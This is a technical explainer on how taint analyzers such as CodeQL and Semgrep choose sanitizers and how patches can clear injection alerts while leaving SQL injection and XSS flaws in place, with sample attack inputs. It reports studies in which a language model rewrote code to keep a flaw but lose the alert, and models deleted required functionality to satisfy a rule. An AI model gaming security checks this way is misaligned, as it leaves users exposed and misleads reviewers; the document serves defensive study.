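# Injection fixes that silence a taint analyzer without removing the vulnerability

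## How does a taint analyzer decide to raise an alert, and what makes the alert go away?

An injection flaw lets input act as part of a command, a database query or a web page when the programmer meant it to be plain data. Most such flaws come from programs that build queries by joining strings, which the program treats as plain text but the database parses as structured instructions. A taint analyzer looks for these flaws in source code without running it. It follows untrusted data through the program and raises an alert where that data can reach a dangerous operation. Many projects run a taint analyzer on every proposed change, and an alert can block the change until somebody clears it. However, an edit as small as one added function call can clear the alert without removing the flaw.

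### One handler, two patches

Take a web shop whose server, written in JavaScript, looks up an order by its number:

```js
app.get("/orders", (req, res) => {
  const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + req.query.id;
  pool.query(q, (err, result) => res.json(result.rows));
});
```

`req.query.id` is text from the web request. A visitor who sends `17` gets order 17. If the visitor sends `0 OR 1=1` instead, the server runs `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 0 OR 1=1`, which returns every order in the table because 1=1 is true for every row.

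Suppose an analyzer flags this handler and two developers each write a patch. The parameter patch keeps the value out of the query text:

```js
pool.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = $1", [req.query.id], ...);
```

Here `$1` is a placeholder, and the value is sent to the database separately. The database determines the query's structure from the query text alone, so it treats `0 OR 1=1` as a single value. That value is not a valid number, so the query fails with an error. GitHub's *Database query built from user-controlled sources* recommends this fix. The page documents the SQL injection rule of CodeQL, the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning.

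The escaping patch leaves the concatenation alone and wraps the value in a function that doubles every single quote:

```js
function escapeQuotes(s) { return s.replace(/'/g, "''"); }

const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + escapeQuotes(req.query.id);
```

`escapeQuotes` is meant for values that sit between quotes in the query. A single quote ends a text value in SQL, and two in a row stand for an ordinary quote character inside one. GitHub's *Incomplete string escaping or encoding* gives this function as a fallback for such values when a project can't use a proper escaping library. But the order number doesn't sit between quotes, and the input `0 OR 1=1` doesn't contain any, so `escapeQuotes` returns it unchanged and the visitor still gets every order.

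This mistake was the main example in Su and Wassermann's 2006 paper *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, which gave what they describe as the first formal definition of SQL injection. In the example, a shop page doubled the quotes in two inputs, a user name that the query put between quotes and a card type that it compared with a numeric column. Sending `2 OR 1=1` as the card type returned all the card numbers in the database, because that input contains no quotes to double.

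If `escapeQuotes` is on the analyzer's list of safe functions, the alert disappears after either patch.

### How the analyzer reaches its verdict

The analyzer first turns the program into a graph. Each node is a value at some point in the code, and an edge means that data may pass from one node to the next. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript* describes how CodeQL does this, and other taint analyzers follow the same basic design. Some nodes are sources, where untrusted data enters the program, such as `req.query.id`. Others are sinks, where untrusted data is dangerous, such as the first argument of `pool.query`. The analyzer propagates taint from sources to sinks. Here the parameter is tainted, so the string built from it is tainted, and so is the variable `q`, which is passed to the sink.

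Tracing taint through the project's own code is largely mechanical. Calls into outside libraries are harder because the analyzer often has no source code for them and relies on hand-written models. GitHub gives the example of `path.resolve`, which turns a relative file path into an absolute one. Whoever controls the input still controls at least part of the output, so the model marks the output as tainted when the input is.

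A sanitizer is a function whose output the analyzer treats as safe. CodeQL calls it a barrier. According to GitHub's *Module SqlInjectionConfig*, which documents CodeQL's SQL injection rule, a barrier removes the node from the graph, which breaks every path through that node. This happens regardless of what the function does to the text. In GitHub's tutorial on writing custom rules, the sanitizer is any call to a function named `checkPath`, so the rule would accept a `checkPath` that returned its argument unchanged.

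A guard is a yes-or-no check that has the same effect. The handler might begin with `if (!isOrderId(req.query.id)) return;`. An analyzer that recognizes `isOrderId` as a guard treats the parameter as safe after that line, because execution continues only if the check succeeds. Again, the analyzer does not verify that the check is adequate. Bearer's *Unsanitized user input in SQL query*, a help page for another scanner, discusses a query almost identical to the one used here and suggests either prepared statements or testing the value against the pattern `/[0-9]+/`. That pattern matches any text that contains a digit, including `0 OR 1=1`.

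Analyzers ship with lists of sanitizers and guards, and a project can add its own functions, such as `escapeQuotes`, to them. Such an addition is called a sanitizer annotation, and it tells the analyzer to treat the function as a sanitizer or guard. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* announced that projects can add these annotations for CodeQL in a configuration file. Previously, they had to write custom analysis code.

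### Two propositions

The analyzer's verdict and the safety of the code rest on different conditions.

- Alert condition: the analyzer raises an alert if some path runs from a source to a sink and avoids every recognized sanitizer for that kind of flaw.
- Safety condition: the code is safe if, for every input, the inserted text stays a single piece of data when the database parses the query.

The alert condition depends on reachability in a graph and does not involve the grammar of SQL. Let S be the set of sources, T the set of sinks for one kind of flaw, and B the set of recognized sanitizers for that flaw. The analyzer raises an alert exactly when the graph contains a path n₀ → n₁ → … → nₖ with n₀ in S, nₖ in T and no nᵢ in B.

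The safety condition depends on the query's parse tree, which has the whole statement at the root and the individual words and numbers at the leaves. Su and Wassermann observed that harmless input fills exactly one branch of this tree. In `WHERE id = 17`, one node covers the inserted `17` and nothing else. If the inserted text is `0 OR 1 = 1` instead, the database reads the condition as `(id = 0) OR (1 = 1)`, because SQL binds `=` more tightly than `OR`. The inserted text now includes part of the first comparison, the `OR` and all of the second comparison, so no single node covers exactly that text.

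A year later, Wassermann and Su stated the same idea more compactly in *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities*. They split the query into three parts, σ₁σ₂σ₃, where σ₂ is the inserted text. σ₂ is "syntactically confined" if the grammar has a symbol X such that the start symbol can produce σ₁Xσ₃ and X can produce σ₂. A program is vulnerable if some input can make it generate a query in which the inserted text is not confined.

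The definition of "data" needs to be more precise. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti pointed out that an attacker can send `exit()` where a query expects a number. The text fills exactly one node of the tree, as a function call, so the 2006 test accepts it by default, and the database runs a function the attacker chose. They also found harmless queries that fail the test, for instance when a program joins a file name and extension from two inputs inside one quoted string. Under their rule, an injection occurs when any inserted symbol falls outside a finished value, which is one with nothing left to compute, such as a number or a quoted string. The safety condition works better if "data" means text inside such values. This doesn't change the verdict on either patch, but it does add `exit()` to the inputs that `escapeQuotes` fails to stop.

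A taint analyzer can raise an alert on safe code. GitHub warns that CodeQL's whole-program analysis may report flows that cannot happen when the program runs. The developer may also have used a sound escaping library that the analyzer has no entry for, which GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* mentions as a reason to dismiss an alert as a false positive. The analyzer can also miss unsafe code, as it does with the escaping patch. The same happens when data passes through a library call that the analyzer has no model for, because it stops tracking the taint there even though the data still reaches the sink.

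Taking `escapeQuotes` off the list of sanitizers would let the analyzer catch the numeric case it now misses, but every correct use between quotes would then raise a false alarm. Whether the function is an adequate sanitizer depends on the sink context, the exact position in the query where the text lands. It is adequate for `WHERE name = '…'`, at least on a database with no other escape characters, because every output it can produce stays data between those quotes, but it is inadequate after `WHERE id =`. Wassermann and Su criticized the taint analyses of their day for ignoring context when they sorted functions into sanitizers and functions with no bearing on security. Their example was also a quote-escaping function used on a numeric value.

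CodeQL's categories are somewhat finer. According to GitHub, a barrier applies to a specific vulnerability type, so a function that makes text safe for a web page need not count as making it safe for a database. But the quoted name and the bare number are both SQL injection sinks, so a barrier for SQL injection covers both.

Analyzers use the weaker condition because they can compute reachability in a graph for a large program in reasonable time. Ray and Ligatti conclude that no static analysis can detect injection attacks precisely, so any tool that works without running the program has to either miss some attacks or raise some false alarms. For the hard part, deciding whether a function really makes text safe, taint analysis relies on a list that people write.

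### Five ways for an alert to vanish

Code scanning runs again after a new commit to a pull request. GitHub says the alert closes if the commit fixes the problem, but the new scan shows only that the alert condition no longer holds. At least five kinds of edit produce that result.

1. A real fix. The parameter patch is one. Converting the order number to an integer before it joins the query would be another.

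2. An inadequate sanitizer. The data still flows from source to sink, through a function or guard on the analyzer's list, and some inputs come out the other side still able to change the query. This is the escaping patch.

3. A flow that the analyzer can no longer follow. The edit routes the data through an operation that the analyzer has no adequate model for, and the path breaks although no sanitizer is involved. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, took 172 flows that CodeQL reports in real vulnerabilities from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. They had a language model rewrite one function per flow, with three attempts each and with instructions to keep the flaw and lose the alert. It succeeded on 26.2% of the flows. When the same model saw only the function and an instruction to tidy it up, it cleared none of the alerts. The model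 was trying to lose the alert, so the figure says little about how often honest repairs go wrong this way. It does show that such edits are within easy reach for anyone who keeps changing flagged code until the scan is clean.

4. Suppression. A developer can add a comment that switches off the rule for a line, exclude a file from the scan, or dismiss the alert in the web interface. On GitHub a dismissal applies to every branch, and later scans raise no alert on the same code. The vulnerable program is exactly what it was, but GitHub records the reason for the dismissal, and somebody can reopen the alert.

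5. Deleted functionality. A handler that no longer queries the database has no sink. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, saw language models do this under pressure from an analyzer. The task required a server to accept connections from outside its own container, a rule flagged the setting that allowed it, and the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The rule concerns network exposure and not injection, but the mechanism carries over. A server like this also resists attack, simply because no attacker can connect to it.

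A silencing fix is a patch that removes the alert but leaves the vulnerability, whether or not its author intended that. Lunghi and colleagues use a similar label, "Silenced", when the alert has cleared and the program is still insecure. Lost flows and suppression can also produce silencing fixes, but the subject here is the kind that uses an inadequate sanitizer. A suppression comment is easy to see in the code, while the escaping patch adds a plausible security function at the line the analyzer flagged, where a reviewer would expect one. Better models of library calls, the natural remedy for a lost flow, wouldn't bring the alert back. The analyzer already followed the order number to `escapeQuotes` and stopped there because that function is on its list of sanitizers.

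Telling the two patches apart therefore requires a different oracle, or procedure for deciding whether a fix is correct. A re-scan checks only the alert condition. An exploit test attacks the running program and reports whether the attack succeeded. Here it could be a short script that sends `0 OR 1=1` to the shop and counts the orders returned. The parameter patch would pass this test and the escaping patch would fail it, but a pass would show only that the safety condition holds for the inputs tested.

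## Which functions does an analyzer accept as sanitizers?

The escaping patch clears the alert only if a rule written before the patch existed makes the analyzer treat `escapeQuotes` as a sanitizer. Some rules name a particular library function, and others depend on the shape of an expression, the name of a function, the type of a value or the presence of a check. CodeQL documents its rules class by class, so you can work out how each one would apply to a given patch.

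### Known library functions

The simplest rule accepts a specific function from a known library. CodeQL's *Module RegexInjectionQuery* covers C# programs in which user input becomes part of a regular expression (a text search pattern). It lists `Regex.Escape` as a sanitizer, a .NET function that makes special characters match literally. If a patch changes `new Regex(term)` to `new Regex(Regex.Escape(term))`, the analyzer stops tracking the taint at that call and closes the alert. This is correct because `Regex.Escape` is designed for this purpose and runs the same code for every caller.

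Other entries are looser. CodeQL's *Module Shared* holds the sanitizers that several JavaScript rules for cross-site scripting (XSS) have in common. XSS is the injection flaw in which input becomes markup or script in a web page. One entry has a condition attached: it accepts the library `serialize-javascript` unless the caller sets the `unsafe` option. Another accepts any call to `encodeURI`, `encodeURIComponent` or `escape`, which encode text for use in a web address. Suppose the order page offers a retry link, and a developer clears an XSS alert like this:

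```js
res.send("<a href='/orders?id=" + encodeURI(req.query.id) + "'>Retry</a>");
```

The analyzer treats the output as safe because of that entry. But `encodeURI` doesn't encode single quotes, equals signs or parentheses, so the input `x'onmouseover='alert(1)` closes the single-quoted address and adds an attribute that runs a script when the pointer moves over the link. The same call would have stopped this attack if the address had been in double quotes, which `encodeURI` does encode.

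An analyzer can also misjudge which value a listed function has made safe. SonarSource's *The security analyzer detects more vulnerabilities* announced a correction for this error. PHP's `mysqli_real_escape_string` returns an escaped copy of a string and leaves the original unchanged. SonarSource's example program makes the escaped copy but then puts the original into a second query, and the old analyzer raised no alert on that query. The correction separates sanitizers, which return a new value, from validators, which check the existing one.

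### The shape of the code

Lists of library functions don't cover the escaping code that projects write themselves, which is often a one-line text replacement. CodeQL recognizes some of these replacements by their form. In JavaScript, according to CodeQL's *Class Shared::MetacharEscapeSanitizer*, a global regular-expression replacement (one with the `g` flag, which replaces every match) counts as an XSS sanitizer if it involves `<`, `'` or `"`. The description doesn't restrict the replacement text or where the result ends up.

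`escapeQuotes` fits this description. Its body is `s.replace(/'/g, "''")`, a global replacement involving a single quote. It was meant for SQL, but the rule concerns web pages, so consider a handler that prints an unknown order number back to the visitor:

```js
res.send("No order " + escapeQuotes(req.query.id));
```

The analyzer follows the parameter into `escapeQuotes`, stops at the replacement and raises no XSS alert. The input `<script>alert(1)</script>` contains no quotes, so it reaches the browser unchanged and runs.

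The rule does exclude some bad escaping. `s.replace("<", "&lt;")` changes only the first angle bracket and isn't global, so the alert should stay. (A separate CodeQL rule, which GitHub documents, looks for incomplete escaping of this sort.)

The equivalent rule for Go is broader. It accepts a regular-expression replacement involving any HTML metacharacter, and also any call to an escape function. CodeQL's *Class SharedXss::MetacharEscapeSanitizer* states that these rules "do not attempt to reason about correctness or completeness of sanitizers". The analyzer stops tracking taint at every matching replacement or call, whether or not it makes the text safe, so missed flaws of this kind are a known result of the design.

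### Names

Some rules go by what the programmer called the function. For regular-expression injection in JavaScript, CodeQL's *Module RegExpInjection* lists a class called `RegExpSanitizationCall`, which covers calls to a function "whose name suggests" that it escapes the special characters. Take this patch:

```js
function escapeRegExp(s) { return s.trim(); }

const pattern = new RegExp(escapeRegExp(req.query.q));
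```

The function only strips spaces from the ends of the text. Going by CodeQL's description, the name is enough and the alert closes.

An analyzer can also accept a guard as a sanitizer because of its name. CodeQL's *Module TaintTracking* lists the class `AdHocWhitelistCheckSanitizer`. The documentation of an add-on library, advanced-security's *Module TaintTracking*, gives the form this class recognizes: `if(<isWhitelisted>(x))`, which sanitizes `x` in the "then" branch. The angle brackets stand for any function with a suitable name.

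Neither page lists the names, but the source code does. The CodeQL commit *Apply suggestions from code review* (Kristensen, 2020) edited the pattern that matches them. The pattern accepted a call with exactly one argument if the function's name contained "safe", "whitelist", "valid", "allow" or "auth", with exceptions for words such as "unsafe" and "author". The commit added an exception for "invalid". Before that, CodeQL would have treated the branch where `isInvalid(x)` returns true as safe. `isDisallowed` still matched after the change because it contains "allow". CodeQL still documents the class, though the word list may have changed since 2020.

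Here is a patch that relies on this rule:

```js
function isValidId(s) { return s.length < 20; }

if (!isValidId(id)) return res.sendStatus(400);
```

The attack text `0 OR 1=1` is eight characters long and passes the check. An analysis that uses this guard class would treat `id` as safe after the check because the check's name contains "valid". A strict digits-only check named `isOrderId` would not match the name rule, so that rule could not clear the alert.

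A guard class affects only the queries that include it, so the patch might silence one CodeQL query but not another. CodeQL's *Class TaintTracking::SanitizerGuardNode* advises defining these classes as precisely as possible. If two classes overlap, any query that includes either one applies the effects of both to the calls they share.

Going by names makes some sense, because a name is usually the best available hint of what the programmer intended, and the analyzer can read it even when it hasn't loaded the package containing the function's body. Most functions called `isValidSomething` probably do validate something. But "valid" might mean that the input is short enough or present in a form, and neither property has much to do with SQL. Names are least reliable in patches written in response to an alert, because the person choosing the name is trying to make the alert go away.

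### Checks

For JavaScript, CodeQL also accepts certain regular-expression guards as sanitizers in every taint-tracking configuration, including the one for SQL injection. CodeQL's *Predicate RegExp::isGenericRegExpSanitizer* describes two kinds of pattern that qualify. A string counts as safe if it matches a pattern that describes the whole string, such as `^(foo|bar)$`, or if it does *not* match a pattern such as `\W`, which finds any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. Bearer's `/[0-9]+/` is neither kind, so CodeQL should keep its alert if a developer relies on it.

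This is a much more careful rule than one that goes by names, and it still accepts an inadequate fix for the order lookup:

```js
const id = req.query.id;
if (/\W/.test(id)) return res.sendStatus(400);
const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + id;
```

The check rejects `0 OR 1=1` because it contains spaces and an equals sign, and `exit()` because it contains parentheses. But it accepts `id`, which the database treats as a column name instead of a value. The condition becomes `WHERE id = id`, which is true for every order that has a number, so the server returns them all. The same check would have been adequate if the query had put the input between quotes.

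For Go, CodeQL's *Module RegexpCheck* treats a call to a regular-expression match function as a guard for untrusted web addresses, with no stated condition on the pattern. A developer might protect a redirect by testing whether the target matches `example\.com`. The address `https://evil.test/?example.com` also matches, and going by that description, the analyzer would not flag the redirect.

C# has a rule for a related flaw, in which an archive contains a file name like `../../index.html` and the program unpacks it outside the intended folder. CodeQL's *Class StringCheckSanitizer* takes a call to `String.StartsWith()` as a sign that the program has confined the path to a permitted folder. Consider this patch:

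```csharp
string dest = outDir + "/" + entry.FullName;
if (dest.StartsWith(outDir)) entry.ExtractToFile(dest);
```

The `StartsWith` condition is always true because the previous line put `outDir` at the front of the path. A file name containing `..` can still lead outside the folder, but going by the description, the analyzer would accept the path as validated. A correct fix looks almost the same in the code, but it resolves the `..` parts first and then calls `StartsWith` on the result.

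Some guards leave much less room for error. CodeQL accepts `whitelist.includes(x)`, and if the list is an array of values the programmer wrote, `x` can only be one of those values after the check passes. The XSS library also has a guard that tests for quotes, which CodeQL documents specifically for text inside an HTML attribute, so the sink context is at least part of that guard's definition.

### Types

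An analyzer can also treat a value as safe based on its type, even if no listed function or check has handled it. CodeQL's *Module Sanitizers* for Java includes a class for values of simple types that are unlikely to carry taint, such as numbers. If a patch to a Java version of the shop writes `int id = Integer.parseInt(...)` and builds the SQL query from `id`, a CodeQL query that uses this class drops the alert. That's correct for the order lookup, since an integer can't contain an `OR`.

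*InspectJS* (2021), a paper on automatically finding missing entries for CodeQL, gives a less obvious example. A program passes data from a web request to a function of Mongoose, a library for the MongoDB database. MongoDB queries can be structured objects, so an attacker may be able to send an object containing query commands where the program expects text. CodeQL treats a call to `replace` as a sanitizer here because the result is always a string, whichever characters `replace` changes. This reasoning wouldn't work for SQL, where the dangerous input is already a string.

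### Semgrep's patterns

Semgrep, another widely used scanner, makes the choice explicit. Its rules are short files of code patterns, and a taint rule can have a field called `pattern-sanitizers`:

```yaml
pattern-sanitizers:
  - pattern: escapeQuotes(...)
```

The three dots stand for any arguments. Semgrep treats any subexpression that matches the pattern as sanitized. If a SQL injection rule includes this entry, Semgrep doesn't flag the escaping patch. An entry can also match the source text with a regular expression, so a rule's author can accept functions by name, much as CodeQL's name classes do.

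The default setting reaches further than the word "sanitizer" suggests. Suppose a rule accepts `sanitize(...)` and a developer writes this:

```js
const rows = sanitize(await pool.query(
  "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + req.query.id));
```

Some code sanitizes the rows a query returns, perhaps to make them safe for a web page, but the injection has already happened by then. Semgrep's documentation gives a short example of this pattern, `sanitize(sink("taint"))`. Semgrep doesn't report it because everything inside the call counts as sanitized. With the `exact` option, which is off by default, only the call as a whole counts as sanitized.

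A second option, `by-side-effect`, handles functions that check a value in place and return nothing useful. Semgrep's example is Python code that calls `check_if_safe(x)` and then uses `x`, on the assumption that the call guarantees `x` is safe. The rule's author has to make sure that assumption is true. If `check_if_safe` only logs a warning, the rule still clears the alert.

### The case for accepting more

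Accepting fewer sanitizers would add false alarms, and there are already many. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, cite earlier research in which most developers would adopt a tool only if its false-alarm rate was below 15–20%. They ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of 110 Java projects, picked the ten queries with the most false alarms and reviewed 50 false alarms from each. They sorted these 500 false alarms into five groups. In the largest group, with 183 false alarms (36.6%), CodeQL had missed a constraint, check or transformation that made the code safe.

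One of the 183 comes from Apache Jena, a toolkit for graph data. A dataset name passes from a web request to a function that deletes a directory. The program first calls `isRegistered` to look up the name among existing datasets and reports an error if it isn't there. It also resolves the path under the configured database folder. These steps prevent the requester from choosing an arbitrary path to delete. CodeQL had no model of the dataset registry and reported an injection into a file path.

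The 36.6% figure overstates how much a longer list of sanitizers would help. Three of the ten queries supply 119 of the 183 cases, and in those the analyzer missed something other than validation or sanitization, such as the fact that the request only influenced which branch ran, or that a number could never grow large enough to matter. So at most 64 of the 500, about 13%, had missed validation or sanitization as their main cause. The proportion also varies by flaw. It was 24 of 50 for file paths, while the most common cause for SQL queries built by concatenation was that the code never ran in production (25 of 50). Each query contributed 50 alerts regardless of how many it raised, so none of these percentages describes the typical CodeQL report.

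Sanitizers are one of the few things a tool's maintainers can add to reduce false alarms. Any path that avoids every sanitizer on the expanded list also avoids every sanitizer on the original list, so the analyzer would already have reported it. Adding a sanitizer can therefore only remove alerts, but some of those alerts may be for real vulnerabilities.

Suppose a function lies on *n* flows from a source to a sink that have no other sanitizer, and it is adequate for *a* of them. The analyzer raises *a* false alarms if it doesn't accept the function and misses *n* − *a* flaws if it does. A team that considers one missed flaw as bad as *r* false alarms should accept the function when *a* > *r*(*n* − *a*). If the function is adequate for 95 of 100 flows, the team should accept it as long as a missed flaw is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. `escapeQuotes` might well meet that standard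 in a project where nearly all queries put values between quotes.

This calculation suits existing code better than it suits patches. The 95% applies to programmers who chose the function to escape a quoted value. Someone writing a patch may choose it to clear an alert, so the share of adequate uses among such patches could be much lower.

Sajadi and colleagues also measured the effect of making CodeQL accept more code, using refinements that suppress the patterns they had found. The refinement for validation and sanitization removed 61 of the 64 false alarms it targeted, but only 234 of 14,988 (1.6%) in the wider set, largely because many of the functions it recognizes belong to particular projects. All the refinements together removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms, but also 7 of the 56 alerts that pointed to known vulnerabilities. The filter for test and example code removed some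 of those seven alerts, and overlapping filters for trusted values and for sanitization removed the others. The 56 alerts came from only seven vulnerabilities, so the one-in-eight loss is a rough estimate at best.

### Learned and machine-written entries

Most of the sanitizers missing from an analyzer's list are specific to one project. A project can declare its own, as GitHub now allows in a configuration file, but somebody has to notice that one is missing and declare it correctly. Researchers have tried to infer sanitizers from code instead. *InspectJS* describes the basic reasoning, which is that an unknown function may be a sanitizer if data from a known source passes through it and reaches a known sink. Each sanitizer added to the list then helps to identify others.

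The inference depends on most of the code being correct. If many programs put `escapeQuotes` between a request and a numeric comparison, the same reasoning would suggest that `escapeQuotes` is a sanitizer there, and the common mistake would become an analyzer rule. *InspectJS* itself predicts sinks, where an error is less dangerous because it produces a false alarm that a developer can see, while a wrong sanitizer produces no alert. The tool found sinks missing from CodeQL's hand-written models, and CodeQL's maintainers adopted some of its suggestions.

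Language models can propose entries from a wider range of evidence. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) presents AdaTaint, which uses a language model to suggest sources and sinks from a project's functions, commit history and documentation, then tests the suggestions with symbolic validation.

A stronger check is available when the entry only describes where data goes. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, had a language model write 97 such entries, called taint flow models, for methods in six large Go programs. Each model lists the flows that a method allows, and their algorithm tries to prove from the types and pointers in the code that every other flow is impossible. Where this isn't enough, it works out what conditions the called methods would have to satisfy and checks those.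 It proved the models sound for 93% of the methods they covered, and the proven models caused no new false alarms.

That 93% doesn't apply to sanitizers. Data flows through `escapeQuotes`, and a correct flow model would record that. The absence of a flow can't show whether the function's output is still dangerous at a particular sink.

Sajadi and colleagues came closer to testing machine-written sanitizer rules. They gave two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, 50 tasks. Each task supplied one false alarm, the project's code and the CodeQL query that raised the alarm. The agent had to change the query so that it no longer reported the pattern but kept every known true alert. With the researchers' refinements as templates, the agents succeeded on 56% and 62% of the tasks. Without the templates, both succeeded on 28%.

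Even these figures are weak evidence of whether the new rules accept too much. The known true alerts all came from two of the ten queries, the ones for file paths and XSS. The test therefore couldn't detect whether the rules suppressed true alerts from the other eight, including the query for concatenated SQL. An agent could have made that query accept every function with "escape" in its name and still met the requirement.

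## How can an accepted sanitizer still let an injection through?

`escapeQuotes` fails in the order lookup, and on some databases it also fails when the input is placed between quotes. Whether it fails there depends on a server setting that does not appear in the program.

### One function, three positions

Suppose the shop looks up customers by name and orders by number, and passes both inputs through `escapeQuotes`. In each row of the table below, a visitor tries to add a condition that is true for every database record. The two dashes start an SQL comment, so the database ignores the closing quote that the programmer wrote after the value.

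| Position | Input | What the database receives | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between quotes, standard SQL | `x' OR 1=1 -- ` | `name = 'x'' OR 1=1 -- '` | One text value |
| Between quotes, MySQL's default mode | `x\' OR 1=1 -- ` | `name = 'x\'' OR 1=1 -- '` | The value `x'`, then `OR 1=1` |
| Bare number | `0 OR 1=1` | `id = 0 OR 1=1` | The value `0`, then `OR 1=1` |

In standard SQL, only an unpaired single quote can end the text value. The manual for OpenLink Software's database explains the doubled-quote notation and describes backslash escapes as an extra, which an administrator can switch off for compatibility with other SQL databases. `escapeQuotes` always outputs quotes in pairs, so no input can end the value early and the function is adequate here.

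MySQL does interpret backslashes by default. According to MySQL's *String Literals*, both `''` and `\'` stand for a quote character inside a text value. In the second row, the visitor's backslash uses up the first of the two quotes and the other one ends the value. A version for this position has to double backslashes as well:

```js
// inadequate in MySQL's default mode
s.replace(/'/g, "''")

// adequate there, between single quotes
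s.replace(/\\/g, "\\\\").replace(/'/g, "''")
```

If the administrator enables the `NO_BACKSLASH_ESCAPES` mode, a backslash becomes an ordinary character and the original `escapeQuotes` is adequate again. The program is identical in both cases, so an analyzer that reads only the program can't tell them apart. The connection's character set can matter too. MySQL's *Client Programming Security Guidelines* warns against older PHP escaping functions that ignore it, because attackers can bypass them with invalid multibyte characters.

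Library authors also struggle with these differences. OWASP, a web security organization, maintains a Java library called ESAPI whose `encodeForSQL` function relies on a separate encoder for each database. *ESAPI esapi-java-legacy 2.6.2.0 SQL injection filtering bypass2*, a bug report by uglory (2025), claimed that an attacker could bypass the function when it used the MySQL encoder's ANSI mode. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-5878* (2025), version 2.7.0.0 disabled the function by default. OWASP now documents the MySQL encoder as "not easily made safe".

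The third row is the order lookup again. MySQL's documentation calls it a common mistake to protect only text values, and suggests putting quotes around the number in the query. The database then converts the text to a number and drops anything after the digits. This fix changes the query around the value and leaves the sanitizer as it is, so `escapeQuotes` still needs the backslash correction.

A WordPress plugin called Simple Personal Message shipped the numeric mistake as a security fix. The WordPress Plugin Directory had removed the plugin because of an SQL injection flaw. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *Security Tip for Developers* (2017) shows the patch that got it back in, along with a correct one:

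```php
// inadequate
$id = esc_sql(esc_attr($_GET['message']));
$wpdb->get_results("SELECT * FROM $table WHERE id = $id");

// adequate
$wpdb->get_results($wpdb->prepare(
    "SELECT * FROM $table WHERE id = %d", $_GET['message']));
```

The inadequate patch runs the value through two standard WordPress functions, `esc_attr`, which is for HTML attributes, and `esc_sql`, which is for quoted text in SQL. Neither function changes `0 OR 1=1`. The directory removed the plugin again after Plugin Vulnerabilities reported that the flaw was still there.

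An analyzer that lists `esc_sql` or `escapeQuotes` as a sanitizer for SQL injection accepts all of these calls, because the list entry doesn't specify the database product, the server mode or whether the value is in quotes.

### Escaping that misses part of the text

A function can also fail in the position it was written for. GitHub gives an earlier draft of `escapeQuotes` as an example:

```js
// inadequate
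function escapeQuotes(s) { return s.replace("'", "''"); }

// adequate between quotes in standard SQL
function escapeQuotes(s) { return s.replace(/'/g, "''"); }
```

When the first argument of `replace` is a string, JavaScript replaces only the first occurrence. The attack text from the table, `x' OR 1=1 -- `, has one quote, so the inadequate version handles it correctly. A developer who tried that input would conclude that the patch works. If the input is `x'' OR 1=1 -- `, which has two quotes, the function doubles only the first and puts `'x''' OR 1=1 -- '` into the query. The database treats the first two quotes after `x` as a quote character and the third as the end of the value.

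The Semgrep entry `escapeQuotes(...)` matches calls to both versions, so an analyzer using it treats both outputs as safe. The entry doesn't record that a single unpaired quote is enough to end the value. Semgrep and CodeQL each have a separate rule for incomplete escaping. Both rules flag the `replace` call, so a developer who clears the injection alert this way may get a new warning about the function. GitHub rates the CodeQL rule as high precision, while Semgrep rates its own rule, *javascript.lang.security.audit.incomplete-sanitization.incomplete-sanitization*, as low confidence. The Semgrep rule matches the form of the call and doesn't check where the result is used.

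Some patches delete dangerous text instead of escaping it. A developer might remove the word `OR` from the order number:

```js
// inadequate
const id = req.query.id.replace(/or/gi, "");
const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + id;

// adequate
pool.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = $1", [req.query.id], ...);
```

The `i` flag makes the pattern ignore case. Given `0 oorr 1=1`, JavaScript deletes the `or` in the middle, but the letters on either side join to form another `or`, so the database receives `0 or 1=1`.

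CodeQL's *Incomplete multi-character sanitization* describes the same failure in code that deletes `../` from file paths. One pass over `....//` leaves `../`. The page suggests repeating the deletion until the text stops changing, or deleting single characters instead, since removing one can't create another. Repeating the deletion would handle `oorr`, but a visitor could still get the whole table by sending the column name `id`.

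If the developer puts this deletion in a function that the analyzer accepts as a sanitizer, the analyzer treats the function's output as safe. But the database parses the text that remains after the deletion, which the rule doesn't describe.

### Positions that hold a name

A page that lets visitors choose how to sort their orders has to put a column name into the query. In WordPress, a developer might write either of these:

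```php
// inadequate
$sort = esc_sql($_GET['sort']);
$wpdb->get_results("SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY $sort");

// keeps the input to a single name
$wpdb->get_results($wpdb->prepare(
    "SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY %i", $_GET['sort']));
```

The input `IF((SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admins) > 3, id, total)` contains no quotes, so `esc_sql` returns it unchanged. In an `ORDER BY` clause, it makes the database sort by `id` if there are more than three administrators and by `total` otherwise. The order of the results therefore reveals information from a table that the page wasn't meant to expose, and a visitor can learn more by changing the condition. WordPress' *esc_sql()* documentation page gives `ORDER BY` as its example of an unsafe position and adds that the function doesn't protect field names, SQL keywords or unquoted numbers.

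Adding quotes, the remedy for the numeric case, doesn't work for a column name. `ORDER BY 'total'` gives every row the same sort key, so the rows aren't sorted. An ordinary placeholder also fails because it supplies a value where the query needs a name.

For a long time, WordPress had no function for escaping table names. *Add escaping method for table names in SQL queries*, a ticket by tellyworth, pointed this out and added that plugin authors had no guidance on how to do it either. The `%i` placeholder fills this gap. WordPress (2022) planned it for version 6.1 but postponed it after a late problem with search patterns, and the ticket lists 6.2. The placeholder limits the input to one name, but the visitor still chooses the name and can pick a column that the developer never meant to use for sorting. A short list of permitted columns is stricter because it also limits which names the visitor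 can choose.

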